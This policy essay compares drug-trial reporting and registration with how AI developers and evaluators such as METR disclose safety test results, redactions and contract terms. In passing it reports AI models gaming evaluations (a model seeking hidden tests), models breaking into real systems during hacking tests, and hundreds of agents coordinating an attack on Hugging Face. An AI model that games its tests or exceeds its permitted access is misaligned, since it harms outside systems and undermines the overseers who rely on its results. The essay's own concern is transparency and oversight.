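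The FDA can object to a drug sponsor's choice of endpoint, but an AI developer sets its own thresholds and can rewrite them when a model is close to reaching them. The developer may have good reasons, since some early thresholds were badly worded. A drug sponsor can also amend a protocol, but the FDA warns that changing the estimand during a trial can damage the trial's credibility. A public, dated history of changes to each safety policy would let readers judge whether a revision came before or after an unfavorable result.

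### The plan that misses a surprise

AI researchers object that their field moves too fast for fixed plans. The most important findings are often unexpected, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's search for METR's hidden tests. A team that only carried out its plan might have recorded some impressive passes without investigating further.

Drug regulators let researchers analyse their data however they like, as long as they label what they did. The FDA asks researchers to specify in trial reports whether each analysis was planned, added while they still didn't know who had received which treatment, or done after they found out. Readers can then put most weight on the planned analyses and treat the others as leads to follow up. Gringras labelled his finding about question formats in this way.

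The label works less well when the surprise damages the planned measurement. Statisticians still disagree about how to plan for intercurrent events they can't foresee. EIWG (2025), a working group on applying E9(R1), reports a view that the treatment policy strategy handles them best, because it uses the outcome whatever happened along the way, while the other strategies require someone to name the event first. For AI, the treatment policy strategy would have given GPT-5.6 Sol credit for every trick it found. A plan could instead name a panel to rule on unexpected behaviour without knowing how each ruling would change the final score. Drug researchers do something similar when they settle such questions before learning which patients got the drug.

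An unplanned result should be enough to delay a release, but not to justify one. If a tester departs from the plan and gets a model to design a working cyberattack, the model can do it, and no correction for multiple tests changes that. If the tester instead finds a version of the test that the model fails, this shows very little.

The need for secrecy is a more practical difficulty, because publishing every test in advance would help developers train for the tests. Evaluators could instead file a sealed plan with a registry that records the date and unseals it later. The Open Science Framework, where Gringras registered his study, already lets researchers keep a plan private for a limited time.

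An evaluator or developer could abuse sealed plans by filing ten and revealing only the one that turned out well. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted, another registry, flags and blocks near-duplicates, and that compulsory publication after an embargo exposes the unused plans. A registry for AI evaluations would need both rules, and someone would have to check it for plans whose results never appeared.

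## Results that go missing

A registry of trial plans does little good unless somebody checks it against the published results. Researchers have done this many times for drugs, and they have found trials that no journal published, outcomes that changed between the plan and the paper, and harms that prescribing doctors never read about. Selective reporting, which means leaving results out because of what they show, is hard to prove from published results alone because readers can't tell what was left out.

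### Trials that nobody published

Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had once reviewed drugs for the FDA, worked with colleagues to count the trials that went unpublished. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), they took the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants it had approved and looked for a journal article on each of the 74 trials in those reviews.

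| The FDA's verdict | Trials | Published, in line with the verdict | Published as positive anyway | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently positive. The FDA judged 38 of 74 trials (51%) positive. Missing trials account for about half of that gap. If the same 23 trials had remained unpublished but the articles on the rest had agreed with the FDA, 37 of the 51 published trials (73%) would have been positive. The rest of the gap comes from 11 articles that reported disappointing trials as successes.

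Only one of the 23 unpublished trials was positive, whereas about 12 would have been if trials had gone unpublished at random. That gap is good evidence of selection even without internal documents to confirm it, although Turner's team couldn't tell whether the companies had held the trials back or the journals had rejected them.

When Turner's team pooled all the trials of each drug, every drug still beat placebo. But doctors thought the drugs worked better than they really did. The average benefit was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files.

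Turner and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The FDA had judged 15 of them positive, and all 15 were published. Of the 15 negative trials, seven were published as negative, compared with 3 of 36 in the earlier study. The exaggeration of the benefit halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. Compulsory registration probably explains some of the improvement. Still, the other eight negative trials were either unpublished or published as positive.

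### Outcomes that changed on the way to print

In late 2015 a team at Oxford led by the doctor Ben Goldacre spent six weeks checking every new trial in five leading medical journals against its protocol or registry entry. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) found that 9 of the 67 trials had reported their outcomes properly. The other 58 had dropped planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. The average trial reported 76% of its planned primary outcomes and 55% of its planned secondary ones, and added about five unplanned outcomes.

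The team wrote to the journals about all 58. The journals printed 23 of the letters, and two of the five, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*, rejected every letter. Some of the trial researchers replied that they had changed their outcomes for good reasons before seeing any data. That may well be true, and COMPare counted discrepancies without assessing whether each one made the drug look better. But the articles didn't mention the changes, so readers couldn't judge them. All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, a checklist for trial reports under which authors should declare such changes.

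Study 329 shows how much switching outcomes can change a trial's reported result. SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, gave 275 depressed adolescents either a placebo, an older drug or its own antidepressant, paroxetine, for eight weeks. Paroxetine did not beat placebo on any of the two primary and six secondary outcomes named in the protocol. The 2001 article featured four other measures on which it did, and concluded that the drug was effective and generally well tolerated. Staff had written in a 1998 internal document that it would be "commercially unacceptable" to state that the drug had not been shown to work.

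Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, reanalysed the trial using the original protocol and the company's records. On the main depression scale, patients improved by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team also read the doctors' case forms, but the full set ran to about 77,000 pages and it had time to cover only a third of the patients. It counted 11 people on paroxetine with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, while the 2001 article had counted five, under the heading "emotional lability". The team could have found the switched outcomes from the protocol alone, but it needed the company's records to find the missing harms.

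### Three missing heart attacks

Merck's painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, was supposed to be easier on the stomach than older drugs. Merck tested this in the VIGOR trial, in which 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either rofecoxib or an older painkiller, naproxen, for a median of nine months. The primary endpoint was serious stomach and gut trouble, such as bleeding ulcers. This was less than half as common with rofecoxib as with naproxen, at 2.1 cases versus 4.5 for every 100 people treated for a year.

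By November 1999, the independent safety board monitoring the trial knew that 79 patients on rofecoxib had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen. It let the trial continue. A month later, with the ratio still about two to one, it asked Merck for a plan to analyse the heart problems. Merck's plan counted only those reported by 10 February 2000, a month before the cutoff for stomach problems. Documents from later lawsuits showed that the board's chair held Merck shares and agreed to a consulting contract with the company around the time the trial ended.

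The results appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000, with 17 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen. That count left out three more heart attacks on rofecoxib that happened after the February cutoff, so the true count was 20 to 4. The extra cases raised the ratio only from 4.25 to 5, but they mattered for the article's claim that the excess was significant only among the 4% of patients who already had good reason to take aspirin for their hearts. All three were among the other, low-risk patients, where they changed the count from 9 against 4 to 12 against 4. The article also suggested that naproxen might be protecting people's hearts rather than rofecoxib harming them, but the trial couldn't settle that without a placebo group.

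The journal's editors published an "expression of concern" five years later. At least two authors, both Merck employees, had known about the three heart attacks more than four months before the article came out. The authors replied that they had set the cutoff in advance and kept to it.

A plan is meant to stop sponsors from exaggerating benefits, so keeping to it is normally good, but that doesn't excuse leaving out a harm they know about. The two dates also favoured the drug, because Merck counted ulcers, which rofecoxib reduced, for a month longer than it counted heart attacks.

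The FDA had data on all 20 heart attacks, and its advisers discussed them in public in February 2001. Most doctors saw the article instead, and Merck bought more than 900,000 reprints of it. The drug's label got a warning about heart risks in April 2002. Merck withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial found nearly twice the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events in patients taking the drug. An FDA scientist and his colleagues later estimated that rofecoxib had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

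*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting AI tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), cites Vioxx as a warning to AI developers and says that Merck "purposely obscured" the data. Merck has always denied this. Whatever Merck's motive, the regulator had complete files and still did not keep doctors properly informed for almost four years.

### A reporting law that few sponsors had to fear

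Where the 2007 registration law requires sponsors to post results, they normally have a year after collecting the main data. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results for 64% of them, and had met the deadline for only 41%. Companies did better than universities and hospitals, and sponsors that ran many trials did best. Companies have more to gain by hiding a bad result, so their better record suggests that much of the missing data is due to disorganisation.

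The government has not done much better with trials it pays for. In 2022, the health department's inspector general looked at 72 trials funded by the National Institutes of Health whose results had been due in 2019 or 2020. Researchers had posted results on time for 35, late for 12 and not at all for 25.

The FDA can fine sponsors $10,000 a day, before adjusting for inflation, if they ignore a formal notice. It sent the first such notice in April 2021, more than 13 years after the law passed, and only a handful more over the next few years. *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements* (Ramachandran, Morten and Ross, 2021) reports that the FDA had also sent 58 preliminary warnings by April 2021, and that more than 90% of the sponsors that got one then posted their results. The FDA could therefore have recovered many more results by sending more warnings.

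### The file that the sponsor couldn't edit

All of these researchers needed a record that the sponsor couldn't change afterwards. Turner's team had the best one, the agency's reviews. The agency's reviewers judge each trial by its original plan. A company's application must include every relevant study, so the reviews cover the failures as well as the successes, and Turner's team did not have to guess how many trials were missing.

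The FDA traditionally published its reviews only for drugs it approved. When it refused one, the public had to rely on what the company chose to announce. Lurie, Chahal and colleagues (2015) compared 61 of the agency's refusal letters with the companies' press releases. The press releases included about 14% of the FDA's statements about what was wrong. In seven of the letters, the FDA reported a higher death rate among people who took the drug, and only one company mentioned this.

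The FDA began publishing the letters in July 2025 with a batch of more than 200, mostly for drugs it later approved. In September it added 89 more, including some for drugs still without approval, and promised to release new letters promptly. It removes trade secrets and personal information before publishing them. Investors probably benefit most, but researchers can also begin to study the drugs that failed, which Turner's method had to leave out.

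No one outside an AI company has a file like this. An external evaluator knows which tests it ran and may know of some that the developer described, but it doesn't know how many others there were.

### The best of 27

The clearest case of selective reporting in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The votes produce a public ranking. The site let companies test variants of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected matchups from the site and worked out which companies the unnamed models belonged to. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the months before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

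If the 27 variants were equally good and only luck moved their scores, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points above the true value. Singh and colleagues showed that luck affected scores by entering two identical copies of a small model, which ended up 17 points apart.

The Arena's operators replied that private testing was a published policy open to every developer, and that votes after a model's release would correct a lucky score. It is also sensible to build 27 versions of a product and release the best one. But Meta advertised the second-place score of an "experimental" version tuned for conversation, and the version people could download ranked around 32nd when it was added. The articles Turner examined at least described the same drug that doctors got.

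The Llama case concerned users' taste in chatbots, not safety. McCaslin and colleagues, who cite it, say only that something similar might happen with safety tests in future. They do describe a related practice of publishing results only for a model with its safeguards switched on, so that refusals look like inability.

### What METR saw behind the redactions

The best evidence about safety results comes from Anthropic, mostly because it has let outsiders read what it took out. The company publishes long reports on the risks from its own models, and removes some passages from the public versions. In the first report, Anthropic (2025) said it removed text that might help people misuse AI, and commercially sensitive text if publishing it wouldn't do enough good to outweigh the commercial harm. Anthropic gave METR the full text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate.

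Later reviews didn't always include that last step. For a report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages that the public didn't. In the spring it reviewed Anthropic's case that the risk from AI automating research was very low. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion. It relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic hadn't published, and METR didn't assess whether the company was right to leave it out. METR expected the public report to change as a result. It published its original and updated reviews side by side, with an appendix on the differences.

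Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has a section on the scope of its redactions. Two of METR's findings show that what Anthropic withheld mattered.

In an October review of Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with the company that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of the safeguards. They had read examples that the public version left out, and these led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic removed nothing from their review, so they could tell readers how the hidden examples had affected their judgment, though not what the examples were.

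The other concerns how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public version put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version added a central estimate of just under two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

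Anthropic's public sentence fairly summarized its best estimate but left out the range of uncertainty, which included the number readers cared about. A drug trial report leaves out the same kind of information when it gives the average benefit without the margin of error.

So readers of the public report got a somewhat more favorable picture than METR did on two questions. This would be selective reporting if Anthropic had held the material back because it looked bad, but nobody has shown that. Anthropic may have had other reasons, since details of where the monitoring fails would be useful to an attacker, and how much AI speeds up research is valuable to a competitor. In the case of Study 329, an internal document revealed the motive. Turner had no such document, but he had 74 trials and could see that nearly all the missing ones were failures. For Anthropic, there are two known examples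 and no total to compare them with.

There is also some evidence on the other side, because the August report included plenty that a company intent on looking good would have cut. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) took its headline from one such admission, about a gap that lasted eleven months. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from very low to low. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz said the report improved his opinion of the company, assuming Anthropic hadn't silently left out the worst. That assumption is reasonable, but only someone with the full record could check it.

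This evidence does not show that Anthropic hides more than its competitors. METR's *Updates* (2026) lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, and none of another developer's. A gap between the full and published versions of a report can be documented only if an outsider sees the full one. If critics punish companies for documented gaps, companies will learn to show outsiders less.

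### Records that the company lost track of

Developers also leave out information by accident, as universities do with their trials. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026) then asked in a letter which models, tests and dates those runs covered, and whether the company could confirm there were no other incidents.

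Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while collecting material for METR and found a fourth break-in, from January. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first pass flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those and found no further cases as serious.

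Anthropic seems to have left out the fourth incident by accident, because it wanted to disclose quickly and didn't have a complete list of its own tests with internet access. But the omission misinformed the public as much as a deliberate one would have, and it came to light because an outsider was about to look at the files. Casar was right to ask what the 141,006 runs covered, because a count of incidents means little unless readers know what the company searched.

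### Good reasons to keep quiet

Some results should stay private, along with test questions and the weak points of filters. A full account of a biological test might include the questions that stumped experts and the answers that helped them, which together are close to a set of instructions.

Trade secrets are a harder problem. The FDA protects them too, but in medicine they are fairly easy to separate from the safety results. Merck could report 20 heart attacks without revealing its manufacturing process. When the question is whether AI is accelerating a company's research, the same number can be both a safety result and a trade secret. In November, METR reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative on this question. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

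There is a safety argument for withholding this evidence as well as a commercial one, because someone who worries about AI progress getting out of hand has reason not to want every laboratory to learn the fastest method. But as AI gets better at research, the evidence becomes more valuable to competitors, so the argument for withholding it gets stronger as the danger grows. A company that accepted this argument without limit would publish the least when the public most needed the information.

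METR partly solved this problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In its accompanying review of the August report, METR also described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Readers can't inspect the withheld evidence, but they learn that it exists and roughly what it concerns.

Evaluators could go further with a count like Turner's. An outsider with the full text could sort the redactions by whether each one would make a reader more worried, less worried or neither, and publish the totals without revealing anything about the developer's methods. If a report had 40 redactions, of which 30 made no difference, five would have worried readers and five would have reassured them, that would look like honest caution. If the last ten would all have worried readers, they would be right to suspect selective redaction. The sorting would take judgement,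 and a developer might object to some of the decisions, but Turner's team had to judge those 11 articles too.

### Three checklists and no list

Researchers have proposed several standards for reporting AI tests more fully. STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues wrote after consulting 23 experts, covers question-and-answer tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Developers who follow it are meant to report which version of the model they tested, which safeguards were active, how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, and how many times they ran the test. They are also meant to report what result would have changed their minds, and whether there was any notable disagreement about what the results meant.

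These questions are good because a developer that ran a test five times and reported only the lowest score would have to lie to hide the other runs. If some details are too dangerous to publish, STREAM suggests that the developer give them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include a statement from that body in the published report.

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) focus more on who ran a test, who chose and paid the testers, and what access the testers had. They scored 20 reports on frontier models from 2023 to 2025, giving each item 2 points for full information, 1 for a little and 0 for none.

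| What the report should explain | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| How the developer chose and paid the evaluators | 0.15 |

The scores measure only how much a report explained, so a poor test could score well if its report was frank. Reporting varied even within one company, with four Google documents averaging between 0.56 and 1.44. Several of these reports are now old, and some recent ones, such as METR's, explain access much better.

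*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) presents software that gathers published results from many sources into one format, and applies it to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the source left out at least one basic setting that another team would need to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time.

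This last figure is a reason to want more than one source, though it isn't evidence of cheating. Different prompts or settings could easily produce such differences, and with so many settings missing, it is hard to tell whether they did.

All three standards would make published reports more useful, but none would reveal the kind of omission Turner found. STREAM's checklist has no item for a list of every evaluation the developer ran. Staufer and colleagues could score only published reports. Ghosh and colleagues include preregistration in their broader framework, but their software collects what is likely to appear in published documents, and they leave pilot runs and commitments made before a test to other systems. A developer could therefore complete every item for the tests it reported without disclosing that it had run others.

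Medicine has already tried a reporting checklist, CONSORT. Goldacre's team could show that most authors hadn't followed it only because the team had the tr 	protocols and registry entries to check the papers against.

Evaluation Cards might become a weak substitute for a register. Once thousands of results are in one table, readers can see which ones are missing. If a company reported the same hacking test for four models in a row and then stopped, a reader could ask why. The reason might be mundane, such as the models all having reached 100%. But the table can't reveal a test that the company never published for any model, and most of the important internal tests have probably never been published.

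A proper register would have to come from the developer's own records, and it needs a sensible definition of what goes in it, because nobody would read a list of 481 million transcripts. The FDA asks for the studies that bear on whether a drug is safe and works, not for every experiment a chemist tried. The equivalent for a model would be every test that measures one of the dangers in the company's safety policy, on any checkpoint close to the released version. Each entry would give the date, the settings and the score. Computers already log most of this, so the register would be much cheaper to assemble than the records of a drug trial.

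The list wouldn't have to be public. A government institute or an evaluator inside the company could hold it, compare it with the system card and state how many tests the developer had left out and what they had in common. Readers could trust that statement only if they knew the list was complete, and the company's own staff would compile it. The FDA has inspectors to check for completeness. Anthropic found its missing transcripts because it had agreed to show them to METR.

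## Who controls publication, and who picks and pays the evaluator

An outsider who has read a company's files may still need the company's permission to tell anyone about them, depending on the contract. Drug companies and universities have argued over such contracts for decades.

### What a hospital signs

When a university hospital agrees to enrol patients in a company's trial, the two sign a clinical trial agreement that covers payment for each patient, ownership of the data, liability for injuries and what the doctors may publish. A typical publication clause gives the company a month or two to read an article before the doctors submit it to a journal. The company can remove its own confidential information and ask for more time to file a patent, but it can't block publication. In a trial with many hospitals, each one usually has to wait until the joint article is published, or until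 about a year after the trial ends, before it publishes results from its own patients.

Some contracts gave the sponsor a veto over publication. In 1987 Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, agreed to compare the thyroid drug Synthroid with cheaper versions. Synthroid's manufacturer paid for the study, and the contract said she couldn't publish without its written consent. She found that the drugs were equivalent. A leading medical journal accepted her article, but she withdrew it in January 1995, shortly before it was due to appear, because the company objected and the university wouldn't defend her in court. The journal published it in 1997, after the dispute became public.

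Mello, Clarridge and Studdert (2005), in *Academic Medical Centers' Standards for Clinical-Trial Agreements with Industry*, surveyed the administrators who negotiate contracts with trial sponsors at American medical schools, and 107 of 122 schools replied. More than 85% said they would not let a sponsor revise the investigators' article or decide whether to publish the results. The administrators disagreed more about subtler forms of control.

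| Clause | Would allow | Would refuse | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sponsor drafts the article | 50% | 40% | 11% |
| The sponsor inserts its own statistical analyses | 24% | 47% | 29% |
| Investigators can't share data with outsiders after the trial | 41% | 34% | 24% |

Mello's survey relies on answers to a questionnaire, and a school may sign something worse when it needs the money. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) examined 647 protocols for company-sponsored trials that ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of the 456 that mentioned a publication agreement, 393 (86%) gave the company a right to review articles or block them, and only 39 put no limits on publication. These results don't contradict Mello's, because the 86% includes both mild and severe clauses,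 and the protocols are older than her survey and mostly from other countries.

Readers of the published articles seldom learned about these terms. Kasenda's team could see the agreements for 268 published trials, and 197 of the articles (74%) didn't mention them. Twenty-five articles suggested that their authors had been free to publish as they liked, but the protocols for 18 of those trials contained restrictions.

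Such clauses do less harm than they used to, because the investigators' article is no longer the only way results become public. Anyone can see from the registry that the trial exists. The 2007 law requires many sponsors to post the main results, regardless of their contracts with the hospitals, and to disclose with them any agreement that limits what the investigators can publish. If the company wants to sell the drug, it must also give the FDA the results for every patient. The sponsor can still post results late or describe them misleadingly, but it can't use a contract with a hospital to keep a failed trial from the regulator.

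By contrast, if an AI developer blocks an evaluator's report, there is usually no public entry showing that the evaluation took place and no regulator with a copy of the results.

### OpenAI's contract, clause by clause

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with the outsiders who test its models before release. One contract lets the tester use its work for noncommercial research and publication, but the tester can't disclose OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission and must submit anything it wants to publish to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing".

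That last condition is much the same as the one Betty Dong signed. The excerpt doesn't give the grounds on which OpenAI may refuse. The company says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published reports after such a review. But a promise about how OpenAI will use its power to refuse is weaker than a contractual limit on that power. Mello's survey suggests that most medical schools would have asked to change the clause. A commercial firm that runs trials for drug companies would probably have signed it, and the word "Supplier" suggests that OpenAI sees its testers more like such firms.

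The contract also treats the outputs of "Non-Public Models" as confidential, along with any work the tester produced with them. A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it by the tester's proposed publication date. For a model that comes out on schedule, this restriction mostly ends at launch, though the tester still needs approval. But the definition includes "versions and snapshots", so the restriction still covers early checkpoints. It would presumably also cover a helpful-only version, which often reveals the most about dangerous abilities.

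Under this definition, the restriction never lapses if OpenAI doesn't release the model. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short in the company's own alignment tests. An outsider who had tested that model under these terms would need OpenAI's permission to describe its flaws. The public may learn least about the models that did worst, as it learned least about the drugs that did worst until the FDA began publishing its refusal letters.

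The contract terms are also confidential. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing parts of them, because outsiders could otherwise only guess at what evaluators have agreed to.

Another excerpt gives researchers more freedom. Its confidentiality duty ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and researchers don't need OpenAI's approval to publish results from a version that is already public. Two years is a long time in AI, though, and a warning about a model that OpenAI has since replaced may be mostly of historical interest. The excerpt also allows disclosures that a law or court requires, so a legislature could make evaluators report their findings to a regulator without anyone renegotiating the contract.

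OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in free use of its models, though some decline. It says no payment ever depends on the results. In drug trials, sponsors must tell the FDA about any investigator whose pay could depend on how the trial turns out, or who holds a significant stake in the company, and the agency can give that investigator's data less weight. OpenAI's rule prevents direct payment for a favorable result, but an evaluator may still wonder whether a harsh report will lose it the next contract.

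### The terms METR worked under in 2026

METR's note on its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how the approval clause works in practice. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information and intellectual property, and it says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. It was free to publish anything based only on public information. But it warned readers that OpenAI "would have had the legal right to block" conclusions about risk that depended on nonpublic information, and that nobody should treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

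Redactions can be fairly harmless. After METR published its report on GPT-5, a reader asked what was missing. METR's Lucas Sato said the report left out details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said none of it affected the conclusions. Ordinary readers can't check this, but they at least know what kind of material is missing.

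METR had more freedom with the Frontier Risk Report, which it had published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had no right to approve the public report. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could use. A week before publication, METR sent all four companies a draft as a courtesy and made small edits in response.

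The companies had other ways to limit what the report said. Each could redact or anonymise information about itself. METR mentioned redactions only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions, and it says that "a number of interesting pieces of color" were redacted without a note. Each company could also leave the project at any point before it approved its information, and METR would not have announced its departure.

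The problem with the right to leave silently is easy to see in this report, but I worry more about what it would do if it became standard.

If five companies had joined and the one with the worst results had left, readers would have seen the same list of four participants and a more reassuring picture of the industry. Nothing suggests that this happened, but under the report's terms, readers would not have known if it had.

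METR also says that its dependence on good relationships with the companies affected the project's design and smaller decisions along the way. It pushed back on redactions only when they seemed fairly important, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that it considered "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Leaving out such claims is normal editing, but METR doesn't say that it held flattering claims to the same standard. An evaluator that drops only the doubtful criticisms will produce a report that is slightly too favorable.

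In July, about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on a hacking test coordinated an attack on Hugging Face. METR published an investigation of this much more embarrassing incident in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in detail. OpenAI set the range of dates. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including one requested by OpenAI about whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. They agreed to leave out whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned fixes would be effective.

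OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only thirty direct quotations in the public one, so METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR also edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI. It says it stands by its conclusions, but it knew while drafting that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in after the next incident.

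OpenAI also probably gave METR more access than the contract required. It had planned for METR's team to spend two days in its offices, but invited them back twice when they said the data was incomplete, for a total of six days. The team ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, up from about 285. The findings were not flattering to OpenAI. Still, because of the investigation's scope, even thorough and honest work could not answer some of the questions the public would most want to ask.

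Anthropic agreed to broader terms for METR's investigation of the break-ins by its own models. According to Anthropic, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which should help it find out whether they were isolated. Employees can share confidential information with the investigators. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, which is far better than six days. Both sides have to consent to an extension, so Anthropic can still decline to extend an investigation that is going badly for it.

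Anthropic's terms for reviews of its risk reports also changed during the autumn. For the October review of the August report's section on misalignment, Anthropic could veto the whole review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor wording changes and improvements to their methods after its comments. By November, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

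| METR's work in 2026 | What the company could do | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report (May) | Redact information about itself, or leave silently | Mentioned only redactions it considered highly relevant |
| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation (June) | Block conclusions that rested on non-public information | Made no changes to its conclusions or tone |
| OpenAI incident investigation (August) | Redact non-public information | Noted important redactions; edited emphasis and tone after feedback |
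| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment (October) | Veto the review or redact any part | Anthropic redacted nothing |
| Reviews of Anthropic's research speed-up (November) | Redact non-public information | Had the right to disclose redactions and whether they mattered |

The November terms are the best of these for readers. They resemble the trial registry entry that discloses limits on the investigators, but they also let METR say whether the limits made a difference. They give METR less freedom to publish than a hospital's usual contract gives its doctors, who can publish their main results whatever the sponsor thinks of them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, while a drug company couldn't redact the results for a trial's primary endpoint.

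METR also limits what its staff say outside its reports. Under its confidentiality policy, as METR described it in February, they should not comment on AI developers based on non-public information, and should avoid sweeping statements, such as saying that no developer has anything close to a particular capability. New employees practise answering awkward questions. They are also told to be careful about betting on public prediction markets, since a bet could reveal what they know. These rules make it easier for companies to trust METR with secrets, but they also mean that some of the people who know most about the dangers inside these companies can discuss them only in documents that the companies have had a chance to redact.

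### Does needing access make evaluators deferential?

METR doesn't take money from AI companies. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and it no longer accepts donations from employees of frontier developers. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had earlier described a looser rule that allowed donations from employees below senior level if they totaled less than half of METR's funding. She conceded at the time that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". In August 2026, METR said it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

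METR does accept free use of the companies' models. The Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 worth, which METR could probably have covered from its own funds. But the investigation also needed OpenAI to switch off filters that were blocking METR's analysis and to raise its usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. METR can't use donors' money to buy that kind of help, or a second visit to the transcripts.

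The blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with ties like these would have to withdraw from an audit. A reader of the Frontier Risk Report commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

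Gyges is right about authority, since Anthropic can send METR's team home. The charge of deference is harder to judge. A timid evaluator would not have said publicly, as METR did, that one of Anthropic's risk reports didn't support its conclusion and that the company's models might have crossed an early-warning threshold. But METR's own notes describe several times it softened or left out something to keep a company cooperating. It seems willing to publish criticism it can fully defend, but more cautious about other criticism.

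METR responds that these are pilots. Its GPT-5.6 note argued that evaluators and developers can more quickly work out how to do outside evaluations if they avoid "the additional friction of a formalized oversight relationship". This argument has some merit. The Frontier Risk Report had no template, and four large companies might never have agreed to take part if the first version had given them no right to withdraw. Anthropic's later terms suggest that companies give evaluators more freedom as they get used to working with them.

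But progress has been uneven. The GPT-5.6 evaluation came a month after the Frontier Risk Report and had worse terms. The argument for keeping these evaluations informal also gets weaker as companies and politicians begin to treat them as a reason to trust AI companies. METR tells readers not to rely on it for accountability, but few people who hear that a model was "independently tested" will have read that warning.

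Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) in a personal capacity. She argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could verify.

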